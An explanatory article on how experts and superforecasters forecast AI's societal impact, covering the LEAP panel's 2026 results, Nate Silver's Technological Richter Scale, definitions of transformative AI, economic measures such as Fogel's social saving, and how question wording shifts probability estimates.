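# Expert probability forecasts of AI's societal impact and the historical comparisons behind them

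## What these forecasts are and why they refer to past technologies

Expert probability forecasts of AI's societal impact are survey answers in which specialists estimate, in percentages, how likely AI is to have an effect of a given size on society by a given year. Researchers ask panels of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy analysts how likely it is that by 2040 AI will have mattered as much as electricity, or as much as agriculture. Each person gives a set of probabilities and usually a written explanation, called a rationale. The researchers then combine and compare the answers.

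The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that AI experts made in April and May 2026. On average, the experts assigned a 35% chance to an impact comparable to electricity's, 24% to one comparable to agriculture's, 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans, and the remaining 30% to a smaller impact, on the order of credit cards or less. They therefore put about 70% on AI mattering at least as much as electricity, and 35% on its mattering at least as much as agriculture.

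### A probability for every level

The levels come from the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which the statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge* to rank technologies by their effect on society. In the version of the question printed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panelists see six levels and estimate the probability of each. The lowest level is on a par with a leading brand of windshield wipers.

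Suppose an economist gives 1% to the lowest level, 4% to the next, 30% to the level of credit cards, 40% to that of electricity, 20% to that of agriculture and 5% to that of the rise of humans. The six numbers add up to 100%, so she cannot raise one without lowering another. She thinks electricity is the most likely level, but she gives the other levels a combined 60%. She gives a 65% chance (40 + 20 + 5) to an impact at least as large as electricity's. The 20% on agriculture means she sees a one-in-five chance of an impact at that level, not that she expects AI to be a fifth as important as farming.

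Silver numbers these levels 5 to 10, so multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the products gives an expected level. The economist's is 7.89. A colleague who put 100% on electricity, Level 8, would have almost the same expected level, 8.00, but would see no reason to prepare for anything on the scale of agriculture. Researchers therefore collect the whole distribution rather than one best guess.

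Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive differs from forecasting how large AI's impact will be by a given year. The same 2026 survey included both kinds of question. For the date question, the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

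Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% chance that the experts gave AI of having an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. The comparison is rough because one figure uses medians and the other uses averages. The gap may mean that some panelists think AI could rival agriculture without meeting such a demanding definition of AGI, or that they did not check one answer against the other.

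A benchmark forecast is narrower still, because it predicts a score on a fixed set of test tasks. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and panelists in 2025 predicted the highest percentage that any AI model would solve by set dates. Such forecasts can be checked quickly. In the 2026 survey, panelists predicted the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of that year, and every group's median was between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, the organization that runs the measurement, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By contrast, Murphy and colleagues told panelists in advance that nobody would ever resolve the impact question, because it is "inherently subjective."

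A benchmark score also leaves out what people do with the technology. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) presents forecasts for five scenarios but by design draws no conclusions about economic impact. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this omission matters. Most of the experts' disagreement about the economy seemed to come from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from how fast they thought AI would improve. Two people can therefore agree on every benchmark and still give very different answers when asked to compare AI with electricity or agriculture.

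### History as scale and history as evidence

In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster." Murphy and colleagues quote the remark among other claims by company leaders. There is no agreed unit of societal impact for calculating how many times bigger one transition is than another. Forecasters also have no completed AI transitions to consult, whereas someone estimating the chance of rain tomorrow can look up thousands of earlier days.

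Past technologies fill both gaps. They provide a scale for the answer, since "as much as electricity" indicates a size. They also provide evidence that helps in judging which answer is right, because they show how often changes of that size have happened and how they came about.

If someone asks how likely a planned tower is to stand as tall as the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower is only a unit of length. To judge whether the builders will succeed, one would look at how many towers of this height builders have announced and how many they finished. Journalists often use history only as a measure. When Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reported that the fastest scenarios could push growth to levels last seen around World War II, he was giving readers a sense of the size, not claiming that AI resembles a war economy.

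Past technologies serve as a scale for rating AI's impact and as evidence about what that impact will be, and either use can fail without the other. The scale works only if panelists share an idea of how much electricity, for example, changed society. Two people with identical expectations of AI will give different answers if one thinks electricity remade the world and the other thinks it mostly improved on gas lighting. Electricity's value as evidence depends on how closely AI resembles it. Two people may agree entirely about what electricity did and still give different forecasts because only one of them regards its history as a guide to AI.

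Panelists' rationales contain both sorts of reasoning, although neither of the following arguments yields a percentage by itself. One expert, who thought an electricity-sized impact most likely, argued that AI might give ordinary people intelligence as the printing press gave them information, and might raise productivity in services as the Industrial Revolution did for material goods. This expert used history as evidence, reasoning that AI might work through a similar mechanism. Another expert agreed that agriculture and industry offer parallels, but wrote that AI "is unique because it both augments human intelligence and will eventually surpass it." That expert could still use agriculture to mark a size on the scale while doubting how much we can learn about AI from its history.

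In practice the roles are hard to keep fully apart, because the scale also implies how often technologies of each size appear. Silver modeled it on earthquakes, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes the passage in which Silver notes that stronger earthquakes occur less often. The level of electricity is labeled "technology of the century." A panelist who reads that label learns what size the level stands for, but also gets a hint that such technologies appear about once in a hundred years. That hint is evidence, and the panelist sees it whether or not they would have chosen to consult it.

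### Reference classes, base rates and the spread of inventions

A forecaster who uses the past as evidence must choose which past cases to compare with the new one. Those cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a molecule discovered with AI's help will get through Phase I, the first stage of testing in humans. In the background to a question on drug discovery, Murphy and colleagues gave panelists historical industry averages ranging from about 40% to about 55–65%. They also cited a 2024 Boston Consulting Group study that found a success rate of 80–90% among AI-discovered molecules.

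The base rate thus depends heavily on whether the forecaster classifies the molecule as a drug or as an AI-discovered drug. The narrower class looks like a better match, but only 24 of its members had completed Phase I. Closer matches usually leave the forecaster with fewer cases. This tradeoff is worse for AI as a whole than for drugs, because few technologies have changed society as much as electricity, and people disagree about which ones have.

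One popular reference class is general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Factories, homes and hospitals came to run on it, and it made radio and computers possible. Credit cards spread just as widely in many countries, but they don't qualify because they did one main job. According to *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity have tended to have outsized effects on society.

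People generally call an invention a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, so the class contains few failures, and this partly explains its high base rate of large effects. Technologies within the class also differ. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats it as an open question why steam power changed society on a different scale from other technologies, and raises the possibility that a radical change could come without a smaller one as a warning. Placing AI in the class therefore makes a large impact more plausible but does not establish what level of impact to expect.

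Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, and it can lag far behind invention. Driverless taxis, for example, worked by April 2025 but were still rarely used. Waymo, which runs them, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in the United States that month, or roughly 36,000 a day. Murphy and colleagues estimated that Americans were taking some 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, which put the driverless share at about 0.27%.

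Some panelists expected the same of AI more generally. One argued that when productivity rises in one part of the economy, the remaining bottlenecks become more costly, much as a blockage in the Suez Canal does more damage when world shipping grows. This matters for the impact question because its deadline is fixed at the end of 2040. A system that laboratories build in 2036 and most firms adopt in 2045 would have had only part of its effect by then, however capable it was.

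### The panel and its superforecasters

The electricity and agriculture figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute planned roughly monthly waves for at least three years. In the first three waves, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Because many of the same people return, researchers can track how individuals change their minds.

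Most of LEAP's questions are far more specific than the impact question. Examples in Wladawsky-Berger (2025) include the year in which self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips and the share of US electricity that AI will use by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on other waves, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, cover topics such as company valuations and losses from cybercrime. When the Institute announced the panel, it listed accountability among its principles and promised detailed, verifiable forecasts. The impact question is an exception to that promise. The reason to ask it anyway is that figures on taxis, electricity and drug sales don't add up to a judgment about AI's overall effect.

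Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts have been very accurate. Most of those in LEAP's pool qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Murphy and colleagues point to earlier research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck is a poor explanation for their results. But that research used geopolitical questions with definite answers, and it is uncertain how far the skill carries over to comparing AI in 2040 with the invention of farming. Superforecasters serve on the panel mainly as a check on the experts, because they have a proven forecasting record and most have no professional stake in AI.

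### Who wants the forecasts

The panel's designers mainly had government in mind as their audience. Murphy and colleagues recruited experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult anyway, so that an official could see the range of expert opinion instead of the view of whichever expert they happened to consult. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Ezra Karger, LEAP's principal investigator, as saying that "good forecasts matter" if the plausible outcomes include AI automating an appreciable part of white-collar work or using a tenth of American electricity.

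Funders, foreign-policy organizations and investors also want these forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a recommended grant of $1,071,000 over two years, as part of the funder's work on potential risks from advanced AI. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* presented foreign-policy experts' expectations of who will hold the most advanced AI capabilities in 2035 and how governments will oversee them. In *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, Swedroe used the economic forecasts of Karger and colleagues as a guide to how much AI should change a portfolio. These examples do not establish that an official or a fund manager has acted differently because of a forecast.

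The impact question suits some decisions much better than others. An electricity planner needs a quantity, so the forecast of AI's share of electricity consumption is more useful. The distribution over levels of impact is more useful to a government deciding how much to insure against upheaval, because its choice may depend on an outcome that most experts consider unlikely. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favored targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and universal basic income. Retraining might suffice if AI turns out to matter about as much as credit cards, but it would be inadequate for a change on the scale of agriculture, which experts in 2026 gave roughly a one in four chance.

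## Choosing a measure of societal impact

Experts can forecast AI's societal impact by ranking AI against past technologies, predicting whether it will cross a threshold set by a past transition, estimating a quantity that statisticians already collect, or judging whether the outcome will be good or bad. In the same future, AI's impact can be very large by one of these measures and small by another.

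### Silver's scale of technologies

Silver's scale runs from 1 to 10. A half-formed thought in the shower is a 1, a better chicken brine that only one family knows is a 2, and an invention that somebody pays for is a 4. The scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes. Each level stands for about ten times the impact of the level below, and 6s are about ten times as common as 7s. Zvi quotes the full list from *On the Edge* (2024).

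The level names follow the same steps, from a technology of the decade at Level 7 to one of the millennium at Level 9. Level 10 would then come roughly once in ten thousand years. That fits Silver's example of the Holocene, the geological epoch of about twelve thousand years in which humans became dominant and began to alter the Earth.

The tenfold step is harder to define. Even for earthquakes, the size of a step depends on what is measured. An increase of one magnitude means ten times the ground motion but about 32 times the energy, and seismologists have instruments to measure both. In the passage that defines his scale, Silver names no quantity that grows tenfold between credit cards and electricity, and Murphy and colleagues told panelists only that the scale was "roughly logarithmic."

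Treating each level as literally ten times the one below changes the meaning of the forecasts considerably. If electricity's impact (Level 8) counts as 1, Level 7 counts as 0.1, Level 9 as 10 and Level 10 as 100. The experts' 2026 answers then give an expected impact of about 13.8 (0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, plus at most 0.03 for the lower levels), and four-fifths of that comes from the 11% probability of Level 10. Yet according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average level among experts who had answered in both years was only 8.06, about the same as electricity's.

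The Institute's examples differ somewhat from Silver's:

| Level | LEAP description | LEAP examples | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month: commercially successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers | Windshield wipers, Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Technology of the year: disruptive in its field, with some ripple effects elsewhere | VCR | Post-it notes, microwave oven, VCR |
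| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurably impacts daily lives | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media, blockchain |
| 8 | Technology of the century: broadly disruptive in society | Electricity, automobiles | Electricity, automobiles, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: alters the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | Agriculture, the wheel, fire, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
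| 10 | Epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | Humans becoming the dominant species; AI taking that position from them |

The Institute left out nuclear weapons and added the Industrial Revolution, a whole period of change involving many technologies. When Murphy and colleagues reported the results, they illustrated Level 9 with the printing press, an example that panelists had not seen in the question.

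Silver himself spreads his forecast for AI over several levels. Zvi discusses a chart in Silver's book that sorts AI's possible futures by level and by how well they turn out, and marks the level AI has already passed. About a year after the book was published, Silver gave simpler odds in the ChinaTalk interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He saw a 25% chance that AI "blows our socks off" fairly soon and another 25% chance that it does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI becoming more important than the internet or the automobile without fundamentally reshaping human dynamics across a broad range of fields.

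Silver did not state these odds in levels. But his standard examples of Level 8 are the internet and the automobile, so even the slower half of his forecast belongs at the high end of Level 8. LEAP's experts gave a 30% chance that AI would stay below Level 8. Different deadlines may explain part of the gap, because the slower half of Silver's forecast can extend well past 2040.

### Do the disputed placings damage the scale?

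Zvi finds the scale useful but disputes several ratings. He thinks credit cards could be an 8, at least if debit cards count too, because smooth payment is valuable. He finds it odd that the VCR is rated about 6.85, close behind credit cards, when a Post-it note is enough for a 6. He also rejects Silver's rating of blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. To check his view, he ran polls comparing pairs of technologies. Blockchain lost so badly to various 6s that he lowered it to a low 6 at best. Microwave ovens then lost to the 7s, and electricity easily beat the internet and automobiles, although Silver rates all three at Level 8.

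People could see that Silver had misplaced blockchain because they largely agreed on the order of the other technologies, so his error doesn't undermine the scale itself. The polls are limited evidence, however, because the people who answer one blogger's polls are not a representative sample. The polls also show only which of two inventions people think is bigger, not whether it is ten times bigger. They therefore support a ranking of technologies but don't test the claim that the scale is logarithmic.

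Credit cards are a more serious problem because LEAP uses them to define Level 7. A panelist who shares Zvi's view and expects AI to matter about as much as credit cards does not know whether to put her probability on Level 7 or Level 8, which, taken literally, differ tenfold in impact.

The Institute's use of whole levels makes such cases more awkward. Silver puts the VCR near the top of the 6s, credit cards toward the bottom of the 7s and social media high in the 7s. If these positions are 6.85, 7.1 and 7.9 on a logarithmic scale, credit cards had about 1.8 times the impact of the VCR, and social media had about 6.3 times the impact of credit cards. Yet LEAP's version puts credit cards on the same level as social media and one level above the VCR.

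Silver offers no common rule for settling these disputes. He describes Level 7 by effects on everyday life, Level 8 by disruption throughout society and Level 9 by historical importance. He puts nuclear weapons in Level 9 because of what they could do. The examples therefore largely define the levels. A bad example harms the scale, but mostly around the level it illustrates.

Panelists disagreed about what level AI had reached in 2025. Murphy and colleagues found that most panelists with high forecasts thought AI had already passed Levels 5 and 6. Many of them thought it had reached Level 7, and some argued that advanced capitalist societies were already at Level 8, citing AI's effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and biomedical research. Panelists with low forecasts often placed current AI at Level 5 or 6, seeing it as an extension of the internet. If two people rate today's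 AI three levels apart, a gap between their forecasts for 2040 may have little to do with how they expect AI to develop.

A designer could leave out the examples, but the numbers would then be harder to interpret. In Pew Research Center's *The Predictions and Respondents’ Reactions* (2005), experts rated how much change the internet would bring to various institutions, from 1 for no change to 10 for radical change. Two experts who expected the same amount of change might have rated it 5 and 7, and without examples neither they nor the researchers could tell. Examples expose such differences, but they can also bias answers toward the cases they describe.

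### Thresholds from past transitions

Some designers care mainly about the most extreme outcomes and need only one threshold. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a "transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* quotes this as the demanding end of a range of definitions, with smaller reorganizations of industries and effects that AI already has at the other end.

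With a threshold, each expert gives one probability, which researchers can easily average and track from year to year. Karnofsky's threshold also has a rough equivalent on the TRS, because LEAP lists both agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at Level 9. The 35% probability that experts gave to Level 9 or above in 2026 is therefore close to a forecast of his transformative AI by 2040. But a threshold doesn't distinguish between outcomes below it. Someone who expects AI to have as much impact as electricity and someone who expects it to have as much as the VCR would both answer that transformative AI is unlikely.

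Forecasters also have to interpret "comparable". Farming took thousands of years to spread, while industry changed Britain in about a century. Forecasters must decide whether AI has to match the size of these changes, their speed or both, and whether a rise in output would be enough if politics and family life stayed much the same.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish three grades of transformative AI. Narrowly transformative AI causes practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare. Transformative AI causes such change across most important aspects of life and society. Radically transformative AI changes human progress and welfare on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the highest grade, so an AI with effects like electricity's could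 be transformative by their definition but not by his. Two forecasts of "transformative AI" may therefore give probabilities for different events.

Other definitions use more concrete criteria. In one that the Centre for Future Generations summarizes, AI could qualify in any of three ways:

- by accounting for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
- by driving the discoveries behind a transition like the Industrial Revolution;
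- by irreversibly changing power or security, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The Centre prefers a looser definition for its own work, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power." It also mentions Microsoft's threshold of $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check the profit figure, but a company might earn that much without changing society much. The share of wages is closer to what people mean by a transition, although measuring it requires deciding which wages to attribute to AI.

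Such criteria can easily end up describing capability instead of impact. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses the name "Richter 10.0 AI" for a combination of AI that can do practically anything people can, robots that are nearly as versatile, and advances in materials and manufacturing. These could cause a Level 10 impact, but slow diffusion could delay that impact by decades. LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios also describe what AI can do.

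### Quantities that someone can count

Panelists who forecast a published statistic don't have to settle how much earlier technologies such as electricity changed the world. In 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. In 2030, researchers can check that forecast against a survey of workers.

Counting is also difficult because estimates of the baseline can change. Murphy and colleagues showed panelists a baseline of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study. A later version revised the range to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the first baseline but a little over four times the second. It is unclear how much growth the panelists would have predicted if they had seen the later number.

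A statistic can also become harder to interpret as the technology spreads. The panel predicted the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine whose abstracts mention AI. That share was about 3% in 2022, and the median expert expected it to reach 25% to 30% by 2030. Many panelists gave low forecasts because they thought AI would become too ordinary to mention, as computers did. If they are right, a low share could mean either that AI has hardly reached science or that every laboratory is using it.

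Other quantities capture only part of what people care about. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030 and 12% by 2040, but the same amount of power could produce large or small benefits. LEAP's index of white-collar jobs covers six occupations, including lawyers, architects and software developers. The median expert expected those jobs to grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend had continued. The index doesn't measure changes in the work itself, which could be complete for lawyers even if their number stayed the same.

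Economic growth is a broader measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it AI caused. Suppose output grows by 4% in a year when firms adopt AI, build power stations and recover from a recession. To isolate AI's contribution, one has to estimate what the economy would have produced without AI.

The economic historian Robert Fogel made such an estimate for the American railroads in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had considered the railroads indispensable to the country's growth. Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods without them, by canal, river and wagon. He called the extra cost the social saving:

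social saving = (cost per ton by the next-best means − cost per ton by rail) × tons shipped by rail

Suppose trains carry 100 million tons of freight a year at $2.00 a ton, and shipping it by boat and wagon would have cost $2.50 a ton. The saving is 50 cents a ton, or $50 million a year, which is 0.5% of output in an economy that produces $10 billion a year.

Fogel first calculated how much railroads saved on shipping farm goods between regions. Water freight rates were lower than rail rates, so railroads saved money only when he added costs that the rates left out, such as lost cargo, wagon trips to and from the water, and the extra stock merchants would have needed while ice closed the canals. The saving then came to about 0.6% of national product. Adding shorter trips within regions brought the total for farm goods to roughly 2.7%.

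That is less than the American economy of the time typically added in a year. The figure is small largely because much of the Midwest and East already had usable waterways. Fogel held the tonnage fixed, which tends to overstate the saving, since people would have shipped less at higher prices. But the formula omits the railroads' effects other than cheaper transport, such as larger factories serving a national market, or new towns in places no boat could reach. Economists still disagree about how much those effects add.

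For AI, the next-best means might be a human translator, an older program or an ordinary web search. If an AI translation costs a cent and a human one costs $50, the AI saves the customer $49.99 only if she would otherwise have paid for the human one. If she would have gone without, the translation was worth less than $50 to her. The social-saving method requires the forecaster to specify what people would do without AI, which neither the TRS nor a threshold requires. It can also produce a figure of a few percent for a technology that many people would place at Level 8, so an economist who predicts a small gain and a panelist who predicts a technology as important as electricity may be describing the same future.

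Zvi uses a rough version of the same idea in his argument about microwave ovens. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's Claude model that microwaves have saved $4.5 trillion worth of people's time, and compares it with the $2 trillion market value of all cryptocurrencies. This sets an accumulated saving against the price investors would pay for an asset today, and he also treats the market value as unreliable. The comparison helps his case against blockchain, but it does not establish how many times more important the microwave is.

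### Whether the outcome is good

How much AI will change society and whether that change will be good are separate questions. The best-known survey on the second is AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace (2025) reports having led four times since 2016. The respondents are AI researchers, who assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The survey gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one.

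In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Asking only whether respondents were optimistic would not have revealed this. Respondents answered three years ago and were assuming that such machines exist, which they thought had an even chance of happening by 2047, so their answers are not forecasts of how good AI's effects will be in 2040.

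The Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler measure in LEAP's 2026 survey, asking what AI's overall effect on the United States would be over the next 20 years. The share who chose "somewhat positive" or "very positive" was 57.5% among experts, 69.8% among superforecasters and 42.0% among the public. These figures are shares of respondents, whereas the 35% that experts gave to Level 8 is a probability, so the two can't be compared directly. An expert who is sure of a good outcome and one who thinks it only slightly more likely than a bad one may both choose "somewhat positive."

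An overall verdict also requires panelists to weigh unlike things. In the same survey, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, while 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two experts who agree on both points could give opposite overall answers if one cares more about relationships. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024), at Elon University, avoided some of this weighing by asking experts and the American public whether AI's effects would be more positive or more negative in each of several domains of life. Readers who want an overall verdict from those answers have to weigh the domains themselves.

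Survey designers can define a disaster by the number of people killed, so that panelists don't have to agree on what "extremely bad" means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, for example, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. There is no equally simple count for human flourishing.

The size of AI's impact and whether that impact is good or bad may depend on each other. Silver's chart divides each level into better and worse outcomes, and he gives even odds of a good or bad result at Level 10. Zvi is more than 90% confident of at least a substantially good outcome if AI stays at Level 7, but thinks the odds are against humanity at Level 10. Someone with his views would become more pessimistic on learning that AI will be more powerful than expected.

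Asking separately about the size of the impact and whether it will be bad doesn't show how the two are related. Suppose a panelist gives 35% to Level 9 or above and 30% to a bad outcome. The chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, depending on whether she expects the harm to come mainly from powerful AI or from weak AI that people use badly. A government that wants to prepare for a large disaster needs this joint probability, so the designer would have to ask for it directly.

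### What "net impact" leaves unclear

The LEAP question refers to AI's "net impact on human society." The examples suggest that panelists should judge the size of the impact. Agriculture is at Level 9 because it changed nearly everything, even though archaeologists have found signs of poorer nutrition and health in many early farming populations. But "net" often means benefits minus harms, so an AI that cured most diseases and caused a terrible war might come out near zero and belong at a low level despite its large effects. An economist might instead interpret "net" as Fogel would have, and subtract what people would have achieved without AI.

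Panelists' explanations suggest that some of them read the question differently. In the rationales that Murphy and colleagues collected, one skeptic focused on benefits, doubting that AI would bring the average citizen much worth buying and wondering how it would provide better and cheaper health care. Another panelist argued for a high level of impact partly because AI was "disrupting education," which would count toward the size of the impact whether or not students were better off. These two panelists might have given different probabilities even if they agreed on what AI would do.

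The TRS question covers human society as a whole, while the question about positive or negative effects covers only the United States. Electricity transformed rich countries long ago, but hundreds of millions of people still live without it. Similarly, if AI changed American offices and laboratories by 2040 but barely reached rural Africa, a panelist could defend Level 8 for the United States and Level 7 for the world. The question about the United States also has a later deadline, about six years past 2040.

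### Nuclear weapons on all four measures

Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9, though he concedes that they have little obvious effect on the daily life of someone under a superpower's protection. He bases the rating on expected value, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. For example, if there were a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected toll would be a million deaths a year, even in a century without such a war. A panelist who judged only by what had happened so far might rate the same weapons Level 8 or lower. LEAP's wording leaves unclear which approach panelists should take with an AI that, by 2040, could cause a catastrophe but has not done so.

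Whether nuclear weapons count as transformative also depends on the threshold. They look narrowly transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, because they changed warfare far more than they changed work or family life. They probably fall short of Karnofsky's standard, since they did not change how most people live the way farming and industry did. They easily meet the definition used by the Centre for Future Generations, under which a radical change in power is enough.

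Economic statistics, including growth rates after 1945, show very little of the nuclear bomb's importance. Governments spent heavily on warheads, but that spending measures the bomb's cost rather than its impact. A social-saving calculation would compare nuclear deterrence with the larger conventional armies that countries might have kept without it. The result could well be positive, meaning that the bomb saved taxpayers money, but the calculation would omit the risk of destruction for which Silver rated the bomb a 9.

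Two historians could agree on every event since 1945 and still disagree about whether nuclear weapons have been good or bad, because they disagree about how likely a major war was with or without them. One who credits the weapons with preventing a third world war might call them "on balance good," while one who thinks humanity survived several crises by luck might call them "extremely bad."

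## Writing the question and choosing its historical examples

The wording of a question about AI's impact can change experts' answers without changing what they believe about AI. Someone who has never tried to estimate the chance of human extinction, for example, may take a number from the survey page. Researchers have tested some of these effects on questions about AI. They have tested others only on unrelated subjects, so applying those results to a panel of AI experts requires some inference.

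### A list of rare events

The most striking result on an AI question comes from a survey about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. The Institute also put some of the questions to several hundred people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid respondents. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the Institute, describes this group as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States.

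*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger explains the experiment. Respondents first gave their estimates without any help. The median was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The Institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

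Among the same respondents, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from a 2% chance of extinction to 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, that is a drop from 160 million expected deaths to about 270. A government that weighed costs against lives would treat the first figure as an emergency and the second as negligible.

Karger's explanation is that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Someone who means "very unlikely" picks a number that looks small on the form, and 2% looks small when the form uses percentages but very large when it lists the odds of freak accidents.

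The second set of answers isn't necessarily better than the first. In follow-up work, the Institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk was very low. If they only meant that, their choice depended more on the options listed than on how likely they thought extinction was.

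It is also unclear which part of the new version caused the drop. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one person blamed the switch from percentages to odds, since people mostly see percentages used for close contests such as elections and odds used for lotteries. Another blamed the list and suggested a test in which one group would see rare events written as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another would see common events written as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If estimates collapsed only in the first group, the list would be responsible. Asking twice may also have lowered estimates, because a respondent who sees the same question again with a list of tiny numbers may conclude that her first answer was too high.

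As of September 2024 the Institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected both groups to be less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but as another commenter replied, the effect could be much smaller than a factor of several hundred thousand and still be large. A thousandfold drop would take the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI to roughly 1 in 260,000.

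Answers to the impact question can't shift this much overall, because the six probabilities have to add up to 100%. The risk is mostly at the extremes of the scale. If half the panel considers Level 10 almost impossible but writes 5% because that looks tiny, those answers alone add 2.5 percentage points to the Level 10 average, which was 11% in 2026.

Researchers can test which ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts by using events whose frequency they know, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning and falling refrigerators. They can't test comparisons of AI with electricity this way, because those have no known correct answer. In an experiment led by Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking gave more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

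### When specialists misread a question

AI researchers have also given very different answers to questions that look almost the same. In AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, they expected the full automation of every occupation to come more than sixty years after machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap surprised the people who ran the surveys, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

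The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the questions about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the questions about occupations followed a series about particular jobs. Respondents may also have thought of plumbing and nursing when they read "occupations" but of desk work when they read "tasks." The surveys therefore show that experts' forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions, but they don't isolate the effect of a single word.

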